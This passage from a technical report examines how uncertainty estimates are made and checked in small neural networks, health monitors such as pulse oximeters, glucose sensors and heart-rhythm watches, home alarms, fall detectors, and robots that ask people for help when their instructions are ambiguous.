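Temperature scaling requires almost no extra computation. On the digits, it lowered the single network's negative log-likelihood from 0.292 to 0.203, almost matching QUTE's 0.199. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than QUTE, at 0.493 compared with 0.428. The difference was larger in bad conditions. When Ghanathe and Wilton replaced QUTE's weight copying with temperature scaling, the median confidence on digits obscured by fog was 99%, compared with 51% for QUTE.

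Shrinking the network can also reduce overconfidence. Of four sizes of one image classifier, the largest was the most accurate on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, at 89%, but had a calibration error of 43% on corrupted ones. The next largest was 87% accurate on the clean photographs and had a calibration error of 25% on the corrupted ones.

### Two newer monitors

More recent methods add a monitor to a single network. *SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) predicts a layer's output from the previous layer and treats a large error as a warning. On a stream of increasingly corrupted digits, it detected a drop in accuracy after a median of 24 frames, compared with 42 for the plain network's confidence.

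The time and energy figures in *SNAP-UQ* are hard to believe and are not a sound basis for a power budget. On the smaller chip, the speech network took 170 ms alone but 113 ms with the monitor, even though the monitor adds work. According to a note, the version with the monitor was compiled more efficiently. An ensemble took only 200 ms, although running two members in turn should take about 340 ms. The energy figures imply a power draw of about 35 milliwatts on both chips, but these appear to be the chips that Ghanathe and Wilton list at 285 and 25 milliwatts.

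In *TCUQ*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025) have the device compare each output with those of the last few frames and decline to answer when the resulting score is among the highest 10% so far. They call this threshold conformal, but the device receives no information about which answers were wrong, so the threshold controls how often the device declines to answer rather than its error rate. In lasting fog, all the scores rise, the threshold rises with them, and the device goes back to answering most of the time.

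### Lower precision

Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts memory to a quarter and allows faster integer arithmetic. It is the most widely used of the savings, and both *FALCON* and the microcontroller studies use 8-bit networks. The rounding matters most when the network is already unsure. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) proves that the top answer stays the same if every raw score changes by less than half the gap between the top two. If pedestrian scores 2.0 and cyclist scores 1.0, that limit is 0.5, but if cyclist scores 1.9, it is only 0.05.

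Most of the evidence on how quantisation affects calibration comes from language models. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that 4-bit storage raised calibration error, mainly on cases where the model was already uncertain, and a 2025 finding that recalibration could correct this. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection* argues, however, that recalibrating afterwards is not equivalent to preserving the original uncertainty. Both claims can be true, because temperature scaling can correct confidence that is too high on average but cannot restore the order of two answers that rounding has swapped.

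For models that handle both images and text, *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) found that lower precision often improved calibration after training on curated data and worsened it after training on noisy web data. Reducing the precision of the text part raised calibration error by as much as 98%, while the image part was more robust. Training with the rounding in place was necessary to maintain calibration, because rounding a finished model changed the scale of its raw scores. A temperature or conformal margin fitted before compression may therefore be wrong afterwards, so engineers should fit it to the compressed network's outputs.

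Storing a predicted variance in equal steps loses small values. If 8 bits cover variances from 0 to 100 m², each step is 0.39 m², and any standard deviation below 0.44 m rounds to zero. The planner would then treat a good estimate as a perfect one. Storing the natural logarithm of the variance solves this. With a range from −6 to 6, the same 8 bits cover standard deviations from 5 cm to 20 m in steps of about 2.4%. *SNAP-UQ* stores its variances this way.

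### Calculating with distributions

Ordinary software can discard the uncertainty estimate that a sensor or network produces. Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley (2014), in *Uncertain&lt;T&gt;*, examined 100 popular Windows phone apps and found that 22 used GPS, but only one of these, from Pizza Hut, acted on the error radius the phone supplied. The radius was also easy to misread. One phone system drew a 95% confidence circle and another a 68% circle, so the smaller circle belonged to the less accurate reading.

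The paper's main example is walking speed calculated from one GPS fix per second. During a test walk, the average was a plausible 3.5 mph, but the calculated speed was above 7 mph for 35 seconds and once reached 59 mph. If each fix has a 95% error radius of 4 m and the errors are independent, the difference between two fixes has a 95% error radius of √2 × 4 = 5.7 m. With fixes one second apart, the speed error is 5.7 m/s, or 12.7 mph. If speeding tickets were based on this calculation, a driver going 57 mph would have a 32% chance of a ticket for exceeding 60 mph.

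Uncertain&lt;T&gt; is a data type that holds a probability distribution instead of a single number. The programmer still writes speed as distance divided by time, and the software computes the distribution of the result. A comparison such as "speed above 4 mph" gives a probability instead of true or false. In one example, a walking app praises the user if that probability is above 50%, but complains only if the probability of a speed below 4 mph is at least 90%. With the probabilistic test, the app would have reported a speed above 7 mph for 4 seconds of the walk instead of 30.

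To save time, the software draws samples only when the program has to make a decision. It draws them in batches, of ten for example, and stops once the answer is statistically clear or it reaches a maximum. Close decisions therefore take longest, which makes fixed deadlines harder to meet. The samples also may not be enough to establish either "A is less than B" or "A is at least B", in which case neither branch runs. In a car, the programmer would have to add a safe default for this case.

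The type also assumes that its inputs are independent unless an expert specifies otherwise. Successive GPS fixes often share errors, and with a correlation of 0.9 between their errors, the error in speed would be 4.0 mph instead of 12.7. The shared error cancels in the subtraction, so positive covariance makes the speed more certain, whereas positive covariance between the pedestrian's position and speed made the forecast less certain.

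Bornholt and colleagues wrote prototypes in C#, C++ and Python, and the 2025 blog post *Uncertain⟨T⟩* describes a version for Apple's Swift. Processors that do the same job in hardware have reached the market, but only as development tools. In a comment reproduced on qiksolve, a researcher says that a University of Cambridge team designed such a processor, inspired by Uncertain&lt;T&gt;, and that the spin-off Signaloid is commercialising it. According to *A Technical Deep Dive Into Signaloid's Uncertainty-Tracking Computation Platform*, programs load a distribution into special registers, and ordinary arithmetic then propagates it.

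Signaloid's C0-microSD puts a version of this processor on a board the size of a memory card. RISC-V International's *Signaloid C0-microSD* (2024) describes it as a development board for prototypes, built on a reprogrammable chip. It can also work as a co-processor, which Crowd Supply's *Signaloid C0-microSD* demonstrates with a card-sized computer. According to Signaloid, the board supports only part of the technology, and because its memory is small, it stores distributions at lower precision than the company's other processors.

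In a June 2026 release on Business Wire, the company claimed thousandfold speed-ups over leading computers and expected more from a dedicated chip, the C0-ASIC. It was comparing one run on its hardware with millions of runs on an ordinary processor. That comparison matters for a planner that must estimate a one-in-a-million chance of collision, but much less for the walking app, which can often decide after a few dozen samples.

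## Applying the steps to health monitors

Most health monitors infer what they report. A fingertip clip infers blood oxygen from light, a glucose sensor infers blood sugar from the fluid under the skin, and a watch infers heart rhythm from the pulse at the wrist. In a study, researchers can check each estimate against a blood sample or a hospital recording, but at home the wearer, a doctor or a pump acts on the estimate without that check.

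### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. The displayed estimate is called SpO₂, and the true value from an arterial blood sample is SaO₂. The international standard for these devices, ISO 80601-2-61, measures accuracy by the root mean square error, or Arms. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, defines it over all n pairs of readings from all participants:

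Arms = √[ (1/n) Σᵢ (SpO₂ᵢ − SaO₂ᵢ)² ]

The draft recommends an Arms below 3 percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, an Arms of 3 means that 95% of readings fall within about 6 points of the true value. Someone whose saturation is 87% could then get a reading of 92%.

Because Arms pools everyone, it can hide a bias that affects only some people. Suppose a company tests ten people, two of them with dark skin, which was the minimum under the FDA's 2013 guidance. Everyone's readings scatter with a standard deviation of 2 points, but for the two people with dark skin they are also 2.5 points too high on average:

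Arms = √(0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × (2² + 2.5²)) = √5.25 ≈ 2.3

The device passes, although the Arms for those two people alone is 3.2. The bias matters most near a treatment threshold. If the true saturation is 88%, the oximeter shows 92% or more in 2% of readings without the bias and in 23% with it.

Sjoding and colleagues found such a gap in hospital records in 2020. They compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes, and looked at readings of 92 to 96%, which would reassure most doctors. True saturation was below 88% for 11.7% of these readings from Black patients (88 of 749) and 3.6% of those from white patients (99 of 2,778). In a second set of hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. The records gave the patients' race, not their skin tone. An advisory panel also told the FDA in 2022 that other factors, such as poor blood flow, explain part of the difference. Such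 factors are also a reason to distrust laboratory results, since the volunteers in the standard test are healthy adults.

The FDA draft recommends testing at least 150 participants instead of ten, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. The average error would have to differ between groups by less than 1.5 points at saturations above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points from 70 to 85%. The device in the example would fail the 1.5-point limit. Companies would also have to count every participant and every planned pair of readings, including failed ones, so a device could not improve its score by giving no reading for fingers that are hard to measure.

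A device could still pass with some bias. If the difference were 1 point, a person at 88% would see 92% or more in about 7% of readings, three times as often as someone whose readings were not biased.

For labels, the draft proposes a warning that there is "a range of uncertainty about the displayed SpO2 value". It also recommends a plot for finding the range of true values behind a displayed value, which is what a doctor needs. Another proposed warning is that trends may be more meaningful than a single reading. Subtracting one reading from another cancels a constant bias, but the draft also warns that errors may grow as oxygen falls, in which case the readings understate the drop.

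Sleep studies depend on measuring drops in blood oxygen. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) describes a study from Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group. Oxygen-based scoring identified roughly 20% fewer of the breathing events defined by airflow in Black participants than in white ones. Doctors commonly grade sleep apnoea as moderate from 15 events an hour. If a patient has 18 events an hour and the count is 20% too low, the recorded rate is 14.4 and the grade falls to mild.

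The guidance is still a draft, so it is not binding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, lists finishing it among the agency's second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, and FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a log of device news, showed no final version by 25 November 2026. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* describes a critique by Lipnick, Ehie, Igaga and colleagues, who call the update a great step forward but warn that it may have unintended harmful effects unless it is refined. They note that the problem was first reported nearly 40 years ago.

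Companies are already advertising better figures. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a Philips sensor cleared in July has an Arms of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. If that figure is pooled, accuracy could still differ between groups. For example, an Arms of 2.3% for a quarter of the participants and 1.3% for the rest would also give a pooled Arms of about 1.6%. Buyers should ask for the average error in each group.

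### Glucose sensors and insulin doses

A continuous glucose monitor is a small sensor that people with diabetes wear for days at a time. If it is to drive an insulin pump in the United States, it can qualify as an "integrated" monitor under FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022). The company has to compare the sensor with laboratory blood measurements and show, with 95% confidence, that the share of accurate readings in adults exceeds these limits:

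| Sensor reading | Within 15 mg/dL or 15% | Within 40 mg/dL or 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 85% | 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 70% | 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 80% | 99% |

The tolerance is set in mg/dL for the lowest readings and as a percentage for the others. Over the whole range, more than 87% of readings must be within 20% of the blood value. A reading may not be below 70 mg/dL when the blood value is above 180 mg/dL, or above 180 when the blood value is below 70. At most 1% of readings may show glucose clearly rising when it is falling fast, and at most 1% may show it clearly falling when it is rising fast.

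These are coverage requirements that group cases by the sensor's reading. That suits a pump, which receives the reading but not the blood value. The confidence requirement makes it harder for a sensor to pass with a small study. Innolitics, which publishes summaries of FDA device files, reports that 88.5% of the Dexcom G6's low readings were within 15 mg/dL of the blood value. The lower confidence bound was 85.4%, so the sensor cleared the 85% limit by only 0.4 points.

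The two tolerances make sense once the error is followed to a dose. To correct high glucose, a person or pump divides the distance between the reading and the target by the amount that one unit of insulin lowers glucose. If nothing else changes, glucose then falls by that distance, and ends at

true value − (reading − target) = target − (reading − true value)

The whole sensor error carries over into the resulting glucose level. If the target is 110 mg/dL and the true value is 160, a reading that is 15% high (184) leads to a glucose level of 86, which is safe. A reading that is 40% high (224) leads to 46, which is dangerously low.

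Automated pumps adjust the dose every few minutes, so errors partly cancel if they vary from one reading to the next, but not if they persist. The table does not distinguish between these two kinds of error. An allowance of 1% could mean that every sensor gives one bad reading in a hundred, or that one sensor in a hundred is always wrong. The regulation therefore also requires controls during manufacturing and at product release, and consistent performance throughout the sensor's wear period.

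In 2025, Abbott found that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors were giving readings below the true glucose level. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* explains that, over an extended period, such readings may lead people to eat too many carbohydrates or to skip or delay insulin. A pump with Basal-IQ's rule for stopping insulin at low readings would also withhold needed insulin. By 14 November 2025, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the American College of Physicians' *Alert on continuous glucose monitors* (2025). By 7 January 2026, the FDA's count had risen to 860 injuries, with deaths unchanged at seven, and in February the agency placed the recall in its most serious class.

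HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott glucose sensors recalled after faulty readings linked to deaths* reports that the recall affected about 3 million sensors, and that about 60 of the injuries and none of the deaths were in the United States. These counts aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, because an injury report doesn't prove that the fault caused the injury, some injuries go unreported, and some sensors in the affected batches may have worked properly.

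Errors in the other direction can lead users to take too much insulin, which can cause severe low blood sugar. Abbott recalled some Libre 3 sensors in 2024 for inaccurate readings, and Cardiovascular Business' *Safety update* (2024) quotes the FDA's warning of severe low blood sugar. The recall involved two reported injuries.

None of the methods for estimating a network's uncertainty would have been a dependable defence against the 2025 fault. A sensor that reads steadily low can produce a smooth, plausible trace, and every member of an ensemble would accept it, much as the driving ensemble agreed on the wrong distance to the child. A measurement with different errors helps. The FDA tells patients to use a blood glucose meter when the readings don't match their symptoms or expectations, but this relies on people noticing the mismatch. A second sensor could prompt the check. According to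 its news log, the FDA authorised the first wearable that continuously monitors both glucose and ketones in August 2026. Ketones are acids that build up when the body lacks insulin, so a low glucose reading with fast-rising ketones would be a good reason to check with a blood glucose meter.

### Ranges for glucose forecasts and other estimates

Forecasts add their own errors to the sensor's. *Gluformer* (2022) gives the example of a predicted rise in blood glucose that prompts a patient to take extra insulin. If the rise never comes, the insulin may cause a dangerous low. A range around the forecast would show how likely that is.

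Tan and McBeth (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes*, tested such ranges on data from 25 people with type 1 diabetes. The models received past glucose, insulin, carbohydrates and one other signal, such as heart rate. The table shows results for 30-minute-ahead forecasts with heart rate included. The calibration error is the average gap between stated and observed coverage, and the correlation is between the stated uncertainty and the actual error.

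| Model | Average relative error | Calibration error | Correlation | Low-glucose events detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, a classical method | 5.69% | 12 points | 0.48 | 94% |
| Transformer with dropout | 4.50% | 9 points | 0.23 | 87% |
| Evidential transformer | 4.14% | 3 points | 0.68 | 94% |

The evidential network was the most accurate and best calibrated of the three. If its relative errors followed a bell curve, a 90% range would extend about 8.5% either side of the forecast, so a forecast of 150 mg/dL would have a range of 137 to 163 mg/dL. But ridge regression, which doesn't use a neural network, detected just as many of the lows.

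The comparison is also unfair to dropout. Tan and McBeth built the dropout ranges from epistemic uncertainty alone, which tends to make them too narrow, but built the evidential ranges from both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Dropout combined with a predicted variance might have done much better.

A more basic limit is that the test used the sensor's own later reading as the "true" glucose, so the ranges predict what the sensor will show. For someone wearing one of Abbott's faulty sensors, the ranges could have excellent coverage of the sensor's readings and still be far from the person's blood glucose. The training set also included earlier data from each patient, so the results may not carry over to a new wearer.

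*Uncertainty-aware fourier-encoded attentive Bi-GRU for non-invasive blood glucose estimation* applies conformal ranges, which take their width from past errors, to a related problem, estimating current glucose from light and electrical signals at the skin. It scales each margin by the spread of 200 dropout runs, and few wristbands have enough power to do that many runs for every estimate.

*Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty* uses a single model to produce blood pressure ranges of varying width. The model predicts a lower and an upper limit. The conformal score is the distance by which the true value falls outside these limits, or a negative number if it falls inside. If the predicted limits are 110 and 130 mmHg, a true value of 133 scores 3 and a true value of 120 scores −10. If the ranked score that gives 90% coverage is 4, the method extends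 every range by 4 mmHg at each end. If that score is negative, the ranges were wider than necessary and the method shrinks them.

For wearables, the independent cases are people and not readings, so a thousand readings from ten people say little about the eleventh.

The skin-tone problem can recur too, because coverage can be good on average but poor in one group. *Accelerometry-Derived Digital Biomarkers for Cardiometabolic Risk* (2026), which estimates health risks from wearable activity data, checks its 90% ranges separately by sex and in five racial and ethnic groups. Any team calibrating a health monitor should also check coverage by group, particularly if every wearer gets the same margin.

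### Heart-rhythm watches and the inconclusive result

Some watches look for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke and often comes and goes. An optical sensor checks in the background whether the pulse is irregular. The wearer can also touch the watch for 30 seconds to record an electrocardiogram (ECG), which software classifies as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation or inconclusive.

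A health monitor that reports "inconclusive" declines to answer, which makes its remaining answers more accurate, just as handing over doubtful cases does in a car. In Apple's trial of its ECG app, with about 600 people, the software could not classify 12.2% of recordings. Among the rest, it detected 98.3% of atrial fibrillation and recognised 99.6% of normal rhythms. If unclassified recordings were equally common in both rhythms, the app identified about 86% of all recordings with atrial fibrillation. In 2023, Mannhart and colleagues tested five consumer devices on 201 patients and found inconclusive rates of 17 to 26%. With inconclusive results counted as errors, the Apple Watch detected 85% of atrial fibrillation.

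Whether an inconclusive result is safe depends on what the wearer does next. The cause may be a loose strap, a heart rate outside the range the software handles, or a different rhythm disorder. Someone with a loose strap should try again, while someone with another disorder should see a doctor. If the watch reports only "inconclusive", the wearer has to guess the cause, so the watch should give the cause whenever its software can identify it.

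The Apple Heart Study (Perez et al., 2019) tested the background check on 419,297 people, following them for a median of 117 days. After one irregular pulse sample, the watch took more and notified the wearer if five of six were irregular. It notified 2,161 people, or 0.5%. The researchers mailed ECG patches to those who qualified, and 450 returned usable recordings, 34% of which showed atrial fibrillation.

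The other 66% were not necessarily false alarms, because the rhythm may have returned to normal before the patch arrived. When the watch sent a further notification while the patch was on, the patch showed atrial fibrillation 84% of the time, which is a fairer test. The study could not measure how many cases the watch missed, because people without a notification got no patch. The Fitbit Heart Study, which Lubitz and colleagues published in 2022 with 455,699 participants, used longer runs of irregular pulse, which made the notifications more reliable but left more cases undetected. Its notifications were right 98% of the time on the same kind of test, but among people wearing patches they picked up only about two thirds of those with atrial fibrillation.

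### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Alarms for rare medical conditions are mostly false for the same reason as a car's alarms for unfamiliar images. Suppose a condition is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and a monitor detects 99% of real cases and stays silent in 98% of the others. In 100,000 checks it raises 99 true alarms and 1,998 false ones, so the share that are true is

99 / (99 + 1,998) ≈ 4.7%

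When the same monitor is used on people who have the condition in 1 of 20 checks, 72% of its alarms are true. Where only 4.7% of alarms are true, a second alarm from an equally accurate check would raise the probability that the condition is present to 71%, if the two checks' errors were independent. But a harmless irregularity that triggers a false alarm on a watch will probably trigger another an hour later.

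False alarms wear down the people who answer them, an effect called *alarm fatigue*. In 2014 Drew and colleagues counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day in five intensive care units over 31 days. They examined 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms in detail, and 89% were false. In 2015 Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses in a children's hospital. Only 13% of alarms in intensive care and 1% on the ward required action, and nurses responded more slowly after a run of needless alarms. The study was observational, so busy periods may explain some of the delay. Home users have less training than nurses and can switch the device off.

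For glucose monitors that can control pumps, the FDA regulation requires the label to give the rates of true, false, missed and correct alerts. This is more useful than sensitivity and specificity alone, because a buyer can see how often an alert will be right. But the rates come from the people in the study, and a larger share of the alerts will be false for someone who rarely has low glucose.

Clinicians also find such figures hard to interpret. In 2014, Manrai and colleagues asked 61 doctors and medical students about a test for a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, with a false-positive rate of 5%. Only 14 gave the right answer, that about 2% of people with a positive result have the disease. The most common answer was 95%. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave doctors similar problems in 1998, and 10% of answers were correct when the figures were percentages, compared with 46% when they were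 counts of people. A watch could therefore display "of 100 alerts like this one, about 5 are real".

There is less evidence on how patients interpret a range around a reading. In experiments with 5,780 members of the public, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that a numerical range lowered trust in a figure only slightly, while a vague verbal warning lowered it more. Those experiments mostly used news statistics, and someone deciding on an insulin dose may respond differently. A glucose range of 60 to 95 mg/dL helps only if it comes with advice, such as testing a drop of blood before eating or dosing.

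### What the FDA asks of AI-enabled devices

In January 2025 the FDA published a separate draft guidance on devices that use AI. It recommends that companies report performance with confidence intervals and examine it in relevant patient groups. These intervals describe performance across a study, not the reliability of an individual result. If an algorithm detects 95% of cases, with an interval of 93 to 97%, those figures are the same for a clean recording and a noisy one. To tell the wearer which recording to doubt, the company needs a calibrated uncertainty for each output, or at least a tested "inconclusive" result.

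The binding rule for glucose sensors also sets coverage for groups of readings but does not require a sensor to attach a range to any individual reading. Medical oximeters need FDA review and clinical accuracy tests. The FDA treats oximeters sold for general wellness as a separate category, so similar oxygen readings from two wrist devices may be backed by very different evidence.

Taylor reports that the FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027 include finishing the AI guidance and drafting advice on generative AI. The agency published a discussion paper on generative AI in devices in August 2026, but as of 25 November its news log listed no final version of the general AI guidance.

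Companies also have to plan for recalibration. A margin fitted to last year's sensors may be wrong for a new batch, and changing it can count as changing the device. The FDA lets companies agree on certain changes with it in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*, and in October 2026 it published hypothetical examples for novel devices. A manufacturer that expects to refit its ranges could use such a plan to specify the data it will use, the coverage it must reach in each group of patients, and the result that would make it withdraw the update.

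## Applying the steps to home automation

A home alarm has a cheap sensor and no trained operator. Its owner decides where to put it, whether to test it and whether to leave the battery in. Homes also differ in their rooms, cooking and habits, so an error rate measured in a laboratory may not hold in a particular kitchen.

Owners often don't know when an alarm has stopped working. Field teams surveyed 1,060 households and tested 1,314 alarms for the *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024), commissioned by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. An estimated 16% of US households had no working alarm. Of the households that believed all their alarms worked, 16% had at least one that failed the first test. A third of households with smoke alarms never tested them.

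### Smoke alarms and cooking

A smoke alarm sounds when its sensor signal passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold gives earlier warning of a fire but also causes more alarms from cooking. The earlier formula for alarm thresholds treats a needless alarm as a one-off harm, but an annoyed owner may disable the device and lose its protection against later fires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sensitive alarm detects 95% of fires in time but 10% of owners disable it, while a less sensitive one detects 90% and only 2% disable it. The first gives a timely warning in 85.5% of fires and the second in 88.2%.

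There is good evidence that disabled alarms are common in fires. Safety+Health's *Nearly 60 percent of home fire deaths involve missing, malfunctioning smoke alarms* reports that alarms failed to operate in 17% of fatal US home fires from 2012 to 2016. Of the alarms that failed, 43% had missing or disconnected batteries.

There is weaker evidence that people disable smoke alarms because cooking sets them off. In the CPSC survey, 42% of households with smoke alarms had heard one go off without a fire in the past year, and 77% of those blamed cooking. Only 3% of households reported an accidental fire. But only 85 households suspected that some of their smoke alarms didn't work, and about a quarter of these had disabled one deliberately. Of the twelve that had disconnected an alarm, four called it a nuisance and five said it no longer worked. Some owners may not have told the interviewer that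 they had disabled a working alarm.

UL 217, the American standard for smoke alarms, now includes a test to limit nuisance alarms from cooking. According to NIST, the first edition with such a test took effect on 30 June 2024. UL Standards & Engagement's *Helping to Reduce Cooking Nuisance Alarms with UL 217* describes the test, in which frozen hamburgers cook under an electric grill at full power, 10 feet (3 metres) from the alarms. An alarm fails if it sounds before the smoke reaches a set density. *Performance of New Smoke Alarms and Aerosol Measurements* (Mensch, Veley and Cleary, 2024) gives this limit as 1.5% of light blocked per foot, which is about 14% over 10 feet.

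The same edition added tests with smouldering and flaming polyurethane foam, a common furniture filling, as UL explains. A manufacturer therefore can't pass just by making an alarm less sensitive, because it might then miss the foam fires. The alarm has to distinguish the two kinds of smoke better. *A Study on the Performance of Current Smoke Alarms* (Cleary, 2016) found that no model then on sale would have met all the new requirements.

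Mensch and colleagues compared four new smoke alarm models with six older ones in 120 cooking tests in a mock kitchen. Ionisation alarms detect smoke by its effect on a small electric current, and photoelectric alarms detect it by the light it scatters. The table shows the share of tests in which each type sounded.

| Alarm type | All foods, hood off | All foods, hood on | Grilled hamburgers, hood off | Fried bacon, hood off |
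|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 31% | 8% | 46% | 83% |
| Older, ionisation | 43% | 9% | 75% | 92% |
| Older, photoelectric | 12% | 8% | 17% | 75% |
| Older, both sensors | 21% | 12% | 50% | 67% |

As a group, the new alarms were not clearly better than the older ones at ignoring cooking. The older photoelectric models sounded least often with the extractor hood off, but they did not have to pass the foam tests, so they may have been less sensitive. Turning the hood on reduced alarms from the new models by about three quarters, a larger effect than most of the differences between types.

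The new alarms sounded in 46% of the hamburger tests even though they had passed a hamburger test for certification. The standard lets alarms sound once the smoke exceeds a limit, so these results may not violate it. The mock kitchen was also much smaller than the certification room, and the alarms were only 1.9 metres from the front of the cooker.

Many real kitchens are more like the mock one. In the CPSC survey, 53% of the smoke alarms nearest the kitchen were within 10 feet of the cooker. The fire code described by UL Standards & Engagement permits a distance of 6 to 10 feet only where there is no room to put the alarm farther away and the alarm is certified to resist cooking smoke. Buyers would learn more from false-alarm rates for several foods and distances than from a single pass mark.

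### A wave that could silence a real alarm

The Nest Protect, a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm, let owners silence some alerts by waving an arm near it instead of taking out the battery. ACHR News' *Nest Issues Consumer Safety Notice* (April 2014) reported that laboratory tests had shown people could trigger the feature unintentionally, delaying the alarm in a real fire. Nest stopped selling the device and asked owners to turn the feature off.

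The recall followed on 21 May and covered about 440,000 units. CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014) says that activity near the alarm during a fire could stop it from sounding immediately. Nest had received no reports of incidents or injuries. An automatic update disabled the feature, but only on alarms that were connected to the internet and linked to an account, so other owners had to connect theirs first.

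The gesture detector had to distinguish deliberate waves from other movements. It was likely to make more mistakes in a fire, when they were most dangerous, because people may rush about and wave their arms for other reasons. A low error rate in calm kitchens would be weak evidence of how well it performed in a fire. Letting a gesture silence the alarm only while there was little smoke would have limited the harm, as would requiring the owner to press a button.

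### Detecting falls

Fall detectors have performed much better in laboratories than on real falls. In 2007, Bourke and colleagues correctly separated 240 falls staged by young volunteers from 240 everyday movements by older people, using a single acceleration threshold. In 2012, Bagalà and colleagues tested thirteen published algorithms for worn sensors on 29 real falls. The algorithms detected 57% of the falls on average, and the best detected 83%. During one day of monitoring three people, the algorithms raised between 3 and 85 false alarms.

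Even a much better detector would mostly raise false alarms, because falls are rare. If someone falls twice a year and the detector raises one false alarm a week, it raises 26 false alarms for each real one, even if it catches every fall. If the device first asks whether the person is all right, and the person cancels 95% of the false alarms, fewer than three false alarms a year reach the family, along with the two real ones. The device still needs a rule for when no one answers, since the person may be unconscious, asleep or in another room.

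Stone and Skubic (2015) tested a depth camera in the homes of older people. Their software first detected that someone was on the ground, then used an ensemble of decision trees to estimate its confidence that the person had fallen. They collected a combined nine years of data from 13 apartments. The data included 454 falls, but only nine were real, and trained stunt actors performed the rest.

Nine years is long enough to estimate the rate of false alarms well, but nine falls are too few to estimate how often a detector misses one. If it caught all nine, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it catches at least 72% of such falls. Actors can perform more falls for the test, but they may not fall like a frail person whose knees give way.

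Activity detectors flag breaks in a household's routine. An engineer could record the longest daytime spell without movement on each of 99 ordinary days, then set the alarm to sound when a spell exceeds the longest of these. By the conformal argument, this gives a false alarm on at most 1% of similar days, with no assumption about what other households do. But if the longest spell was four hours, a person who falls could lie on the floor for four hours before the alarm sounds. The recorded days are also a poor guide to days when the household is on holiday or has a relative visiting.

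### Robots that ask for help

A household robot can resolve some of its uncertainty by asking a person. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a rule called KnowNo for deciding when to ask. A language model generates four options for the next action, and the software adds a fifth for anything not listed. The model then gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.

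KnowNo uses conformal prediction to decide which actions are plausible. The error score for each calibration instruction is 1 minus the confidence the model gave to the right action. The scores are ranked, and the accepted error rate determines which one sets the cutoff. If that score is 0.8, the robot treats every action with a confidence of at least 0.2 as plausible. It acts if there is only one such action and otherwise asks for help.

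Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the confidences are 0.55 for plastic and 0.35 for metal, the robot asks which to use. If they are 0.85 and 0.10, it takes the plastic one without asking. For a task with several steps, Ren and colleagues score the whole task by the lowest confidence the model gave to a correct action at any step.

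The table gives the results for 50 trials in which a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences. The target success rate was 75%. The simple rule adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a set level.

| Rule | Tasks completed | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple rule | 72% | 72% | 100% |
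| Never asks | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo nearly doubled the success rate compared with never asking, and needed fewer questions than the simple rule. But it still asked at least one question in nearly every trial. Its guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly, the text given to the model fully describes the scene, and the arm can carry out the chosen action. At a success rate of 85%, a robot that does 20 tasks a day would fail at three on average. Under the guarantee, a misplaced apple counts as the same failure as a metal bowl in the microwave.

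Later tests with harder instructions were less encouraging. In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) wrote clear and ambiguous versions of 1,000 kitchen tasks. A robot should ask which mug to use if the owner might have a preference, but it should not ask whether to wash vegetables for a salad. KnowNo and two other conformal methods typically led the robot to ask either almost always or almost never. In most cases, a language model that labelled its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" did better at including the intended action.

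KnowNo usually failed to tell the ambiguous version of a task from the unambiguous one. It gave the ambiguous version a larger set of actions less than 10% of the time according to the paper's text, but 1% to 40% of the time according to its table, depending on the language model. Ivanova and colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, which are all old now, so current models may do better.

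In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) try to reduce the number of questions by accounting for the conformal rule when training the language model. Their training loss adds a penalty when the set contains both the correct action and a wrong one. In the bowl example, the metal bowl's confidence of 0.35 exceeds the threshold of 0.2 by 0.15, so the penalty is 0.15. If the correct action is missing from the set, this penalty doesn't apply, and training focuses on getting the answer right.

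Wang and colleagues report that their training method led to fewer requests for help than earlier methods, mainly in a simulated grid world. The method should help when the model lacks knowledge, for example about which bowls are safe in a microwave. But the robot can't learn from this training which of two suitable mugs a guest wants, so fewer questions are not always an improvement. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists a method that separates ambiguous instructions from difficult ones, a distinction the robot needs here.

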